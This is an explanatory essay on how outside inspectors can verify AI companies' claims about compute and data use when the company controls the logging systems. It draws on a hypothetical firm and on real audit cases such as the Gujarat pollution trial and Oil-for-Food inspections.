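# Independent verification of compute and data use when the monitored party supplies the monitored system

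## Who is watched, who watches and who supplied the system

Independent verification of compute and data use means checking, from outside, what a company or state says about its use of data and AI computing power ("compute"). *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification broadly as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It lists the amount and location of compute and the origin of training data among the things outsiders can already verify or might be able to soon, and adds that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight.

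Outside verifiers rarely bring everything they need. The company they are checking usually controls the building, machines and records, and it may also pay for the verification. A finding can therefore be wrong even when the person who signed it was honest and careful.

Four roles help distinguish these situations. The *monitored party* is the company or state whose conduct is checked, and the *monitor* is the person or body that checks it. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier, terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security. The *supplier* is whoever built or provided the hardware, software, model or records that the monitor examines or uses to measure. The *operator* runs the data centre or service day to day.

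One organisation can hold several of these roles. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes agreements under which every state is both prover and verifier. Roles also overlap among companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google also develops its own models, so an auditor who wanted records of Anthropic's work on Google's machines would have to ask Anthropic's competitor. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, also has a financial stake in some of the operators. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, it guarantees certain cloud companies a minimum revenue and takes a share of what they earn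 above it, which its finance chief described to investors as getting "paid twice".

Overlapping roles also make it harder to assign blame. When someone misuses rented chips, the customer or the cloud provider may be at fault. Baker and colleagues suggest a reporting duty as a way to tell which, since an operator that was well placed to notice a violation but did not report it may be complicit.

### What a claim looks like

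Companies use compute mainly for training and inference. *Training* means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the training data. *Inference* means running the model afterwards, whether to answer customers or to do work inside the company. Both take place on *AI chips*, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data centre links thousands of these chips into a cluster. Compute is usually measured in *FLOPs*, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A cruder unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip at work or on standby for one hour.

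*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates compute in FLOP by multiplying the chip's peak speed, its utilisation (the share of that peak it achieves), the seconds of activity and the number of chips. Under the audit the paper proposes, the cloud provider compiles the logs and does this calculation itself.

Larkfield, a company invented for this example, runs a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The cluster is small by industry standards: Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. It is still large enough to concern Baker and colleagues, who want oversight of any use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Larkfield also wrote the software that records the cluster's work, keeps the resulting logs, and lends the visiting inspector a workstation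 on which to read them.

Suppose a rule forbids Larkfield to use more than 10^25 FLOP on training in any 90-day period. Its cluster provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. Larkfield declares that 70 per cent went to serving customers, 20 per cent went to training and the chips were idle for the rest. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 4.32 million training hours come to about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within the limit. But if 2.7 million of the hours declared as serving customers were really training, the total exceeds 10^25. Moving those hours, an eighth of the cluster's time, from one category to the other changes neither the number of chips nor the total hours.

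Real proposals require more detail than three percentages. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log every job with its chip-hours, user, chip type and time window and, depending on the kind of job, the model and data involved. Companies would then publish a breakdown, and a third-party auditor would verify it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals are too coarse, because a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, reveals little about compliance with most of the rules that states might want. Monitors therefore need evidence about individual jobs. A plain cap such as Larkfield's does apply to the total, but nobody can trust that total without looking at the jobs that make it up.

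Claims about data concern which data a company used, for what purpose, and whether it has deleted them. Larkfield, for example, promises its customers that it does not train on their conversations and that it erases them after 30 days. Data are harder to track than chips because anyone can copy them, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board gives this contrast as one reason to build verification around compute. A single forgotten backup makes a claim of deletion false, and inspecting the places where the data used to be will not reveal it. Keeping a promise to delete data can also destroy some of the evidence for a promise not to train on them. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log records whether a customer's conversation feeds into training, but it holds no transcript if the company has agreed to retain nothing for that customer.

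### Correct and complete

A declaration is *correct* if it accurately describes the activity it covers, and *complete* if it covers everything it should. The distinction comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies correctness to give assurance that states have not diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness to give assurance that they hold no undeclared material. For two decades its inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. The agency learned why completeness also matters in 1991, when inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, a country that had been under inspection throughout.

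Larkfield's declaration would be incorrect if it recorded training hours as customer service, and incomplete if Larkfield used chips it had listed as idle or ran another 3,000 chips in a building unknown to the inspector. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared use of a known cluster and the existence of an unknown cluster as separate problems, because solving one makes no progress on the other. They also point out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) similarly divides the audit of an AI company into checking that the compute auditors can see follows the claimed allocation and checking that no other compute is hidden from them.

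### From the chip to the published finding

A chain of steps connects what Larkfield's chips do to what an inspector reports, and false information can enter at any step.

Monitoring starts with physical events: chips switch, draw power and exchange data. If the inspector reads the electricity consumption from Larkfield's own meter, the inspector could not tell from the reading alone whether it was false. An independent meter would help, but only to a limited extent. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes a monitor who has only a trustworthy meter. The monitored party still controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states of the machines, and the meter cannot confirm that the declared computation ever ran. Larkfield's inspector would know that the chips in the metered building were busy, but not what they were computing, and would know nothing about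 chips in another building.

Next, software close to the hardware counts what the chips do. Some chips can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement about their identity or the software they run, and a feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that only approved system software starts. According to Baker and colleagues, the chip vendor typically controls this approval, though they think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to the monitor. Whoever holds it becomes a *root of trust*, a component or organisation that must be trustworthy for all later checks to be reliable. At Larkfield the operator wrote the recording software, so a genuine attestation would show that Larkfield's program was running, but not whether it counts correctly.

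The logging program then labels each job, for example as "training" or "customer service". A false label is enough to hide an eighth of the cluster's time, even if the counts are accurate. From the log alone, the inspector could notice only obvious contradictions, such as a customer-service job with no customer. To learn more, the inspector would need *re-execution*, which means running the declared job again on a machine that Larkfield does not control and checking whether it gives the recorded output.

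Someone might edit the stored log before the inspector arrives, but cryptography can make such edits detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing even one comma produces a different string. If Larkfield hands over the hash of each day's log that same evening, it has made a *hash commitment*. The hash does not reveal the log's contents, but if the log is changed later, it will no longer match the hash. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a more flexible kind of commitment, which the monitored party can later open at chosen positions instead of handing over the whole file.

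A commitment shows only that the log has not changed since Larkfield computed the hash. If the log was already false by then, the hash is still valid. To show that the log is true, the monitor has to link the hash to something that Larkfield did not write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing the data that travel in and out of the cluster. The monitor picks one hash from the stored pool, and the monitored party must find the prompts and outputs behind it and send them to a separate facility. The facility repeats the work and rebuilds the exact stream of data packets (150 in the paper's illustration). If the new hash matches the old one, the monitor accepts that the cluster carried out that job.

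Software on the borrowed workstation could omit rows or alter a total, and the inspector would then do correct arithmetic on the wrong figures. Checking the hashes on the same machine would not help, because it could display a match whatever the files contained. The inspector could detect the problem by copying the log to a computer obtained elsewhere and repeating the check. If Larkfield's security rules forbid that, as they might well do at a company guarding valuable models, the inspector cannot tell whether the workstation has been tampered with.

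In the last steps, a human inspector decides which discrepancies matter. Readers of the finding cannot see a lenient judgement unless the working is public or somebody else repeats the measurement. An unannounced repeat measurement is called a *back-check*. Published findings can also omit information that everyone involved has. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini model inside Google's own protected computing environment. Attestation let both sides approve the code in advance, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results. AVERI then reported to Google in confidence, and no safety score for Gemini became public. Dean and Larsen would require a company's published disclosure to include the discrepancies that its auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error rate.

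Larkfield is so hard to inspect because the same company is responsible for nearly every step. If the log, the software's counts and the totals on the screen all agree, the inspector has learned only that Larkfield is consistent, because a competent cheat would make them agree just as an honest company would.

### Who depends on whom

Few real arrangements are as lopsided as Larkfield's. Most combine two or three of the roles, or add a financial tie. One such tie, in which the developer hires its own auditor, is about to become common among American developers. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The auditors will monitor the safety of models, which is a wider task than accounting for compute, but the relation between client and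 auditor is the same.

| Arrangement | How it can distort the finding | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored party supplies the system | The monitor sees only what the monitored party's equipment or records show | Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain, which examines Huawei's own telecoms equipment |
| Seller of the system acts as monitor | An unwelcome finding can cost the seller a customer | Nvidia's software for checking the location of Nvidia chips |
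| Monitored party pays the monitor | The monitor may fear for its fee or its next contract | The auditors whom AI companies are to hire under the White House accord |
| Monitor owns part of the monitored party | An unwelcome finding lowers the value of the monitor's own stake | Oracle, part-owner of TikTok's American joint venture and the checker of its data security |

These cases involve three kinds of dependence. The monitor may depend for money or access on the monitored party or someone else with a stake in the result. Its equipment may come from a party with an interest in what the equipment shows. The monitored party may also have written the records that the monitor reads. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. An inspector whom a government appoints and pays can still read a false total off Larkfield's screen. With a trustworthy laptop, the same inspector can add up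 the hours correctly and still get a wrong result because the hours were mislabelled.

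## What changes when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can be independent of a company in some respects but not others. Its independence depends on who appoints it, pays it and can dismiss it, who grants it access, who may publish the findings, and who offers the next contract. Larkfield's inspector might be appointed and paid by the government but still need Larkfield's permission to enter the building. An auditor hired by Larkfield might be free to publish everything it finds, yet know that Larkfield will choose somebody else next year if the findings are unfavorable.

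Critics usually complain that the company pays. Field studies and a laboratory experiment suggest that the power to choose the auditor does more harm.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that Larkfield has exceeded its training limit. An honest report will cost the auditor some business, *b*. If it files a false report instead, there is a chance *q* that somebody finds out, and the auditor then loses *L*. An auditor who cares only about income reports truthfully when

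q × L > b.

Suppose the Larkfield contract earns the auditor $300,000 a year in profit and would run for another four years if Larkfield stayed satisfied, so b is $1.2 million. If exposed, the auditor would lose its licence and, with it, $5 million of future profit from all its clients. At a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss from lying is only $250,000, so lying is more profitable than honesty. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 24 per cent.

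Back-checks raise q. If a second team remeasured one in five audits and caught nine in ten of the false reports among them, q would be 18 per cent and the expected loss $900,000, which is still too little. Random assignment lowers b. If a regulator chose the auditor by lot every year, Larkfield would have no contract to withhold, and b would fall to whatever bribe the company was prepared to pay. With the same back-checks in place, that bribe would have to exceed $900,000. Accuracy pay raises L, though perhaps not by much. A $200,000 bonus that the auditor forfeits when a back-check exposes a false report adds $36,000 to the expected loss.

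If Larkfield chooses the auditor, a higher fee can strengthen the auditor's incentive to lie. Doubling the auditor's profit on the contract doubles b to $2.4 million. It also adds $1.2 million to L, but the auditor loses that money only if someone exposes the lie. If someone else chooses the auditor, a higher fee gives the auditor more to lose by lying without giving Larkfield more influence over it.

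This simplified condition leaves out the cost of doing the work, which an auditor can save by deciding the result in advance. It also leaves out how large a bribe might be. Larkfield might pay far more than any auditor earns to avoid an adverse report that would halt a training run.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas is a two-year trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, sampled the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

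No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), whereas a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This gap suggests that many auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

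The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system as a control group. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges never audited this class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors for work.

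In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

| Question | Old system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
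| Who can dismiss it? | The plant, or the regulator by withdrawing its certificate | The regulator, but not the plant |
| Who grants access? | The plant, on dates arranged in advance | The same, except for unannounced back-checks |
| Who may publish? | The auditor reports to the plant and the regulator | The same |
| Who offers the next contract? | The plant, for up to three years in a row | A new draw each year |

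Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, without using the results to judge or pay anyone. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

In the control group, 56 per cent of the back-check readings were within the legal limits. Duflo and colleagues compared these readings with the auditors' and estimate that 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19 per cent of back-checks fell in that range and 59 per cent were over the limit. If plants had really kept their emissions just below the limit, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

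Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent but did not disappear. Auditors in the trial still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in back-checks.

Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked both at plants in the trial and at plants that had hired them in the usual way. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the trial plants. Differences in skill or character between firms, such as the trial attracting more honest auditors, cannot explain this gap. The extra income cannot explain it either, because a firm could have spent it on better work for all its clients. A stricter comparison, which sets each firm's reports against the back-checks, found a difference in the same direction, but it is less certain because a difference of that size would occur by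 chance about 12 per cent of the time.

Plants in the trial group also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters.

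This pattern probably arose because accurate reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where they had reason to expect punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the reforms as one package, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the trial group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. This hints that accuracy pay had an effect, though something else might have changed at the same time. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, but pay in the trial averaged only 21,000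 rupees above the market rate, so an auditor who didn't fear being caught would have earned more by continuing to invent readings.

The reforms also did nothing about missing reports, so in the terms used for Larkfield's declaration, the trial made reports more correct but not more complete. Depending on the group and year, 26 to 36 per cent of plants filed no audit, and there are signs that the dirtiest control plants were among them.

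### Choosing and paying are different powers

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports that software now picks each plant's auditor at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say in the match. The plants pay the auditors again, but at a fixed price. This is cheaper than a central pool, and it raises the question of whether payment by the plant does any damage when the plant cannot choose its auditor.

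In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés used a laboratory experiment to test whether auditors report differently when the firm chooses and pays them. Participants playing auditors saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm's practices were good or bad and then had to report one or the other. They gave favourable reports 74 per cent of the time when the firm had chosen and paid them, 60 per cent when it had only paid them, and 64 per cent when it had done neither, according to the paper's online appendix.

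In a second study the overall differences were smaller (69, 64 and 62 per cent) and could have been due to chance. But when the evidence suggested that the firm was probably bad, auditors reported it as good in 42 per cent of cases if the firm had chosen them and in about 20 per cent otherwise. The chosen auditors seem to have been returning a favour, since they did not think more highly of the firm than the other auditors did. The q × L condition leaves out this motive. The participants were about 20 years old on average and were playing for tokens, so the experiment is better evidence about which power matters more than about how lenient a professional would be.

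Who pays the auditor does seem to matter in real factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at companies that supply multinational firms. Auditors found 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. A supplier that pays may also have some say in choosing the auditor, which could explain why this result differs from the laboratory one.

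Familiarity had a smaller effect. Teams that included someone who had audited the supplier before reported 4 per cent fewer violations, even after the researchers adjusted for suppliers' tendency to improve between audits. This is a reason to rotate individual inspectors as well as firms. California already requires companies that report greenhouse gas emissions to change their verification firm every six years.

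The largest test of random assignment took place in Italy, where mayors used to choose the auditors of their own town's budget. A 2011 reform replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw as each auditor's term ended. Because towns switched at different times, Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare those that had switched with those that had not yet done so. The share of auditors who served a second term fell from 57 per cent to 1 per cent, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor repaid 9 per cent more debt and raised their budget surplus by 8 per cent, largely by collecting more property tax.

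Italy's reform took away the mayors' choice of auditor without adding back-checks or accuracy pay, so it helps separate the effect of that choice from the other changes made in Gujarat. Municipal auditors also advise on the budget as it is drafted, and nobody can check that work by taking a second sample. But the study measured town finances, not the accuracy of audit reports, and the reform also brought many new people into the profession. Vannutelli found larger effects where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and could still hope for reappointment, than where the auditor was in a second. That is what one would expect if auditors had been keeping quiet to win the next contract.

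An auditor chosen at random may know little about the town. In a later abstract of the study, Vannutelli reports that the benefits increased with the auditor's expertise and suggests there may be a trade-off between freedom from bias and good information. The reform was also unpopular with some, and in 2019 the large towns won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

### Why reputation is not enough

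Defenders of client-paid auditing argue that auditors have a strong reason to be honest even when the client pays, because their business depends on their reputation. On this view, an auditor that signs false reports will eventually face a scandal that makes its signature worthless.

Reputation gives auditors some incentive to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat's old market. They expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate, as in financial auditing. But they think recent American history shows that even there, reputation does not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

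The argument assumes that the people who value accuracy choose the auditor. When the audited firm chooses, a reputation for leniency can be more valuable to an auditor than a reputation for accuracy. In the laboratory experiment, firms could see how often each auditor had given favourable reports. According to Pensamiento and Valdés, auditors who had given them more than 80 per cent of the time got the first firm's business in 65 per cent of rounds, while stricter auditors got it in 34 to 42 per cent. Reputation can therefore add to b as well as to L.

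The same conflict of interest affects well-known credit rating agencies. A rating agency assesses how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that handled the business side, and that the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Both agencies had reputations to protect, so reputation alone cannot explain this.

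Reputation does even less to keep auditors honest when nobody can prove them wrong. Companies buy carbon offsets to compensate for their own emissions, and an offset's value depends on whether the project behind it would have gone ahead anyway, which no instrument can measure. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) examined 95 projects that had passed an audit and later turned out to have serious problems. Of just over 30 accredited auditors, 21 had assessed at least one of these projects (Energy Connects, *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets*, 2025). The sample included only projects with known flaws, so it can't be used to estimate how often auditors get it wrong in general. But the failures were spread across the profession, which makes it hard for a buyer to punish one firm by switching to another.

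### From chimneys to chips

Gujarat's back-checks worked because the chimneys were still smoking ten days after the audit and the engineering colleges took their own samples. Some facts about compute can also be checked again later. A second inspector can recount Larkfield's chips or take another reading from an independent electricity meter. But a training run that ended last month can't be measured again, so the second inspector can only look at what remains of it, which is mostly Larkfield's log.

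The chance that a back-check system discovers a falsehood is the chance that a second check happens multiplied by the chance that the check reveals the falsehood. If both inspectors read the same false log on the same borrowed workstation, the second check is very unlikely to reveal anything, and raising the share of back-checks from 20 per cent to 100 would make almost no difference. Better incentives would not help either, because they affect only whether an auditor reports what it knows.

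Re-execution is the closest equivalent to a second sample. If Larkfield commits to its records early and someone else can repeat a randomly chosen job on other machines, a back-checker can compare the result with the log. This checks only the jobs that Larkfield declared. Claims about data are harder to verify, because a second search can miss the same forgotten backup as the first. A claim never to have trained on customers' conversations concerns the past, like a carbon project's claim about what would otherwise have happened, and may leave the auditor relying on judgement in much the same way.

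Random assignment and ranking of auditors would also be harder in AI, because only a handful of companies train the largest models. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so random assignment was meaningful and the researchers could rank auditors by accuracy over many readings. An auditor who specialises in large AI developers has few other clients, which makes each contract more valuable to the auditor. With so few audits, a ranking would depend heavily on luck. Learning how one company's clusters and software work also takes time, and a new auditor every year would have to start again. For clients whose books take long to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for periods of more than a year. The company still wouldn't choose its auditor, but the two would have more time to grow close.

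Someone also needs the authority to impose the draw. In *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the trial, attributes part of the reform's success to local conditions: courts that supervised pollution control, active citizens, and broad agreement, including among plants and auditors, that the old system was failing. The American AI companies that are to hire their own auditors will start closer to Gujarat's old system. Having a regulator choose the auditors would not require any new technology, but achieving the effect seen in Gujarat would also require penalties that a company like Larkfield expects the regulator to use.

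## Sanctions inspectors and bank consultants with ties to those they checked

Not letting the monitored party choose its auditor removes one source of pressure on the auditor, but others remain. The United Nations chose the companies that inspected Iraq's trade under sanctions and appointed the experts who tracked North Korea's violations. Iraq still bribed an inspector, and Russia used its veto to end the experts' work while they were investigating its own dealings with North Korea. In New York, by contrast, banks suspected of breaking sanctions hired the consultants who reviewed their transactions, much as Gujarat's plants had hired their auditors.

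### Measuring Iraq's oil

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. Food and medicine ran short there, and in 1996 the UN and Iraq agreed on the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil if the buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. The money would go mainly towards humanitarian goods. By the time the programme ended in 2003, Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil and bought $34.5 billion of goods.

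The fullest account of what went wrong comes from the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Its *Interim Report* (2005) notes that many people blame the founding agreement because it let Iraq choose who bought its oil and who sold it most of the goods.

The UN hired and paid a Dutch company, Saybolt, to check the quantity and quality of the oil as tankers loaded it. Saybolt worked at the Turkish port of Ceyhan and at Mina al-Bakr, an offshore terminal in the Persian Gulf. Flow meters measured the oil at Ceyhan, but Mina al-Bakr had none. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), Saybolt's inspectors were the only check on how much oil tankers loaded at Mina al-Bakr.

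In May 2001 the tanker *Essex* loaded 1.8 million barrels at Mina al-Bakr, the amount the UN had approved, and then more than 200,000 extra. It did the same in August. The committee concluded that two oil companies had arranged the scheme with Iraq's government, and that the oil ministry had bribed Saybolt's lead inspector at the terminal to allow it. Iraq earned nearly €9.4 million from the two extra loads. Saybolt does not dispute that its inspector took a bribe, and the committee had no evidence that anyone else at the company was involved.

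The ship's captain exposed the scheme in September 2001, when he wrote to one of the UN's oil overseers, who supervised Iraq's oil sales, and enclosed two bills of lading (cargo receipts) for each loading. The two sets showed that the ship had carried more oil than the UN had approved. A meter would have given the UN a second figure to compare with the inspector's. Without one, a single corrupt employee could falsify the only measurement, and the UN was lucky that the captain reported the fraud.

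Even without a bribe for a particular false report, a conflict of interest gives a monitor a reason to be lenient, whether or not the monitor acts on it. Saybolt's managing director created such a conflict when he recommended Petroplus, a private client of Saybolt's, to Iraq's oil minister as a buyer. Petroplus then bought 1.5 million barrels in each of two phases of the programme. The director first denied making the recommendation, then admitted it. The committee had no evidence that he profited from it or weakened Saybolt's inspections in return. But he had asked a favour of the ministry whose exports his staff were measuring, and the ministry might have expected one back.

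The committee did not find that Saybolt had systematically failed to do its job. This offers limited reassurance, because Saybolt refused to let the investigators interview its current inspectors, saying that it had reached "the financial limits of its cooperation". The committee pointed out that Saybolt had earned more than $31 million from the programme. The investigators interviewed only two former inspectors, one of them only about the bribe. An inspection company that controls access to its staff can limit what others learn about it, just as a monitored party can.

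Accounts differ on how the UN chose Saybolt. Saybolt told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that it had won the work through competitive bidding. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds 'Tainted' Deals in 'Oil-for-Food' Program* reported that, according to the inquiry, political considerations had overridden UN rules in the award of three of the original contracts, including Saybolt's.

### The goods inspector and the Secretary-General's son

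A second company checked the humanitarian goods as they entered Iraq. Its inspectors compared the shipping documents with what had arrived, and could count, weigh and sample the goods. Lloyd's Register, a British firm, did this work until the UN replaced it in December 1998 with a Swiss company, Cotecna. Opinio Juris' *Oil-for-Food Update* (2005) puts Cotecna's contract at $10 million. The UN renewed it every six months until the programme ended, as Volcker explained in remarks published by Fox News.

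Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, worked for Cotecna from late 1995 until early 1998. After he left, the company paid him at least $2,500 a month, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The UN's conflicts* (2005). RFE/RL reported that the inquiry found he and Cotecna had deceived his father about these payments, which continued until 2004. Cotecna's conflict of interest involved the head of the organisation that had hired it, while the head of Saybolt had one involving Iraq.

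Questions about the connection arose in January 1999, within weeks of the award. The Secretary-General ordered an internal investigation, which took one day and which Volcker called inadequate. A better one might have uncovered the payments six years earlier, when the UN could still decide whether to keep renewing the contract.

The inquiry found no evidence that the Secretary-General had influenced the choice of Cotecna. It later learned more about how his son had helped Cotecna win the contract, and found a document suggesting that the Secretary-General might have known of the bid. In September 2005 it reviewed the matter again and concluded that the evidence was still not sufficient to show that he knew, according to a report carried by ReliefWeb.

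The inquiry also did not find that Cotecna had systematically failed to carry out its inspections. Several witnesses alleged to staff of the US House of Representatives that Cotecna inspectors had taken bribes, but the inquiry's final report makes no such finding. The inquiry left two matters concerning Cotecna unresolved, including payments that benefited an official of another UN agency shortly after the company won its contract.

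The hidden payments gave critics a reason to doubt every inspection, though they may not have affected any. The UN could not easily answer those doubts because it had not known about the payments. Disclosure in 1998 would have let the UN reject Cotecna or accept the risk openly. A random draw like Gujarat's would have given critics less reason to suspect favouritism.

### What honest inspectors could not have stopped

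Inspecting the cargo would not have revealed most of Iraq's illicit income. From autumn 2000 to autumn 2002, Iraq made its oil customers pay a secret surcharge, usually 10 to 30 cents a barrel, into accounts it controlled in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at its embassies. Iraq also demanded kickbacks from the companies that sold it humanitarian goods, generally 10 per cent of the contract. Many sellers recovered the money by raising their prices, so it came out of the UN's account. The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated the surcharges at $229 million and the kickbacks at more than $1.5 billion.

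Saybolt could have counted every barrel correctly, and Cotecna could have weighed every sack of rice, without noticing either scheme, because the secret payments did not change the oil or the goods. Finding the payments would have required bank records or a comparison of contract prices with market prices.

Iraq also smuggled oil outside the programme. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a CIA investigation that put its income from smuggling at $10.9 billion, several times the surcharges and kickbacks combined. The founding documents gave the inspection companies no role in stopping or reporting this trade. The *Essex* affair is the best-known failure of an oil inspector, but it earned Iraq less than a thousandth as much as smuggling did. Having honest inspectors throughout would have made very little difference to Iraq's total illicit income.

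The French bank BNP did have a good view of the secret payments. It held the UN's account and also financed private companies that were buying Iraqi oil. BNP and its affiliates issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit (bank guarantees of payment) for these purchases. Many of the official buyers were shell companies acting for large oil traders, some of whom asked the bank to keep their names secret. The bank's duty of confidentiality to the traders conflicted with its duty to be open with the UN.

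The committee concluded that these divided loyalties had helped the surcharge scheme succeed. Customers used their BNP accounts to pay more than $10 million in surcharges, and the bank's branches and affiliates apparently did not interrupt any of the payments. The committee had no evidence that BNP knew about the payments or approved of them. BNP replied that the UN already knew other companies were involved in the purchases. The committee accepted that the UN had known this in general terms, but said that only the bank could see the details of each transaction.

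In February 2001 the UN's oil overseers warned the Security Council's sanctions committee for Iraq that many of the buyers were small intermediaries unknown in the oil industry. UN lawyers had told the overseers that they had no authority to enforce the ban on unapproved resale themselves. Iraq kept collecting surcharges for another year and a half. It stopped in autumn 2002, after members of the sanctions committee insisted on setting oil prices retroactively and demand for Iraqi oil fell. Governments ended the surcharge by using a power they already had, without needing any new discovery by inspectors.

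### Consultants who reviewed their own clients

When a bank may have broken sanctions, someone has to go through years of old transfers and work out how many were illegal. Regulators rarely have the staff to do this, so the bank often hires a consultant. The bank chooses and pays the consultant, who works from the bank's own records. The consultant then reports the findings to the regulator, but has no power to block payments or punish anyone.

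Between 2013 and 2015, New York's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, settled with three consulting firms over this kind of work.

| Consultant | Client | Period of the work | Settlement | Payment | Suspension from certain new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Financial Advisory Services | Standard Chartered | 2004–2005 | June 2013 | $10 million | One year |
| PwC's regulatory advisory unit | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | 2007–2008 | August 2014 | $25 million | Two years |
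| Promontory Financial Group | Standard Chartered | 2009–2011 | August 2015 | $15 million | Six months |

PwC's case is the clearest because the regulator identified a specific change to its report. Staff at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, following the bank's written instructions, had deleted information from wire transfers that the authorities could have used to spot dealings with Iran and other countries under sanctions. According to WealthBriefing, PwC's report at first described these instructions, but the final version replaced this with a vague reference that would have meant nothing to a regulator. The regulator said that the bank's executives had pressed for changes.

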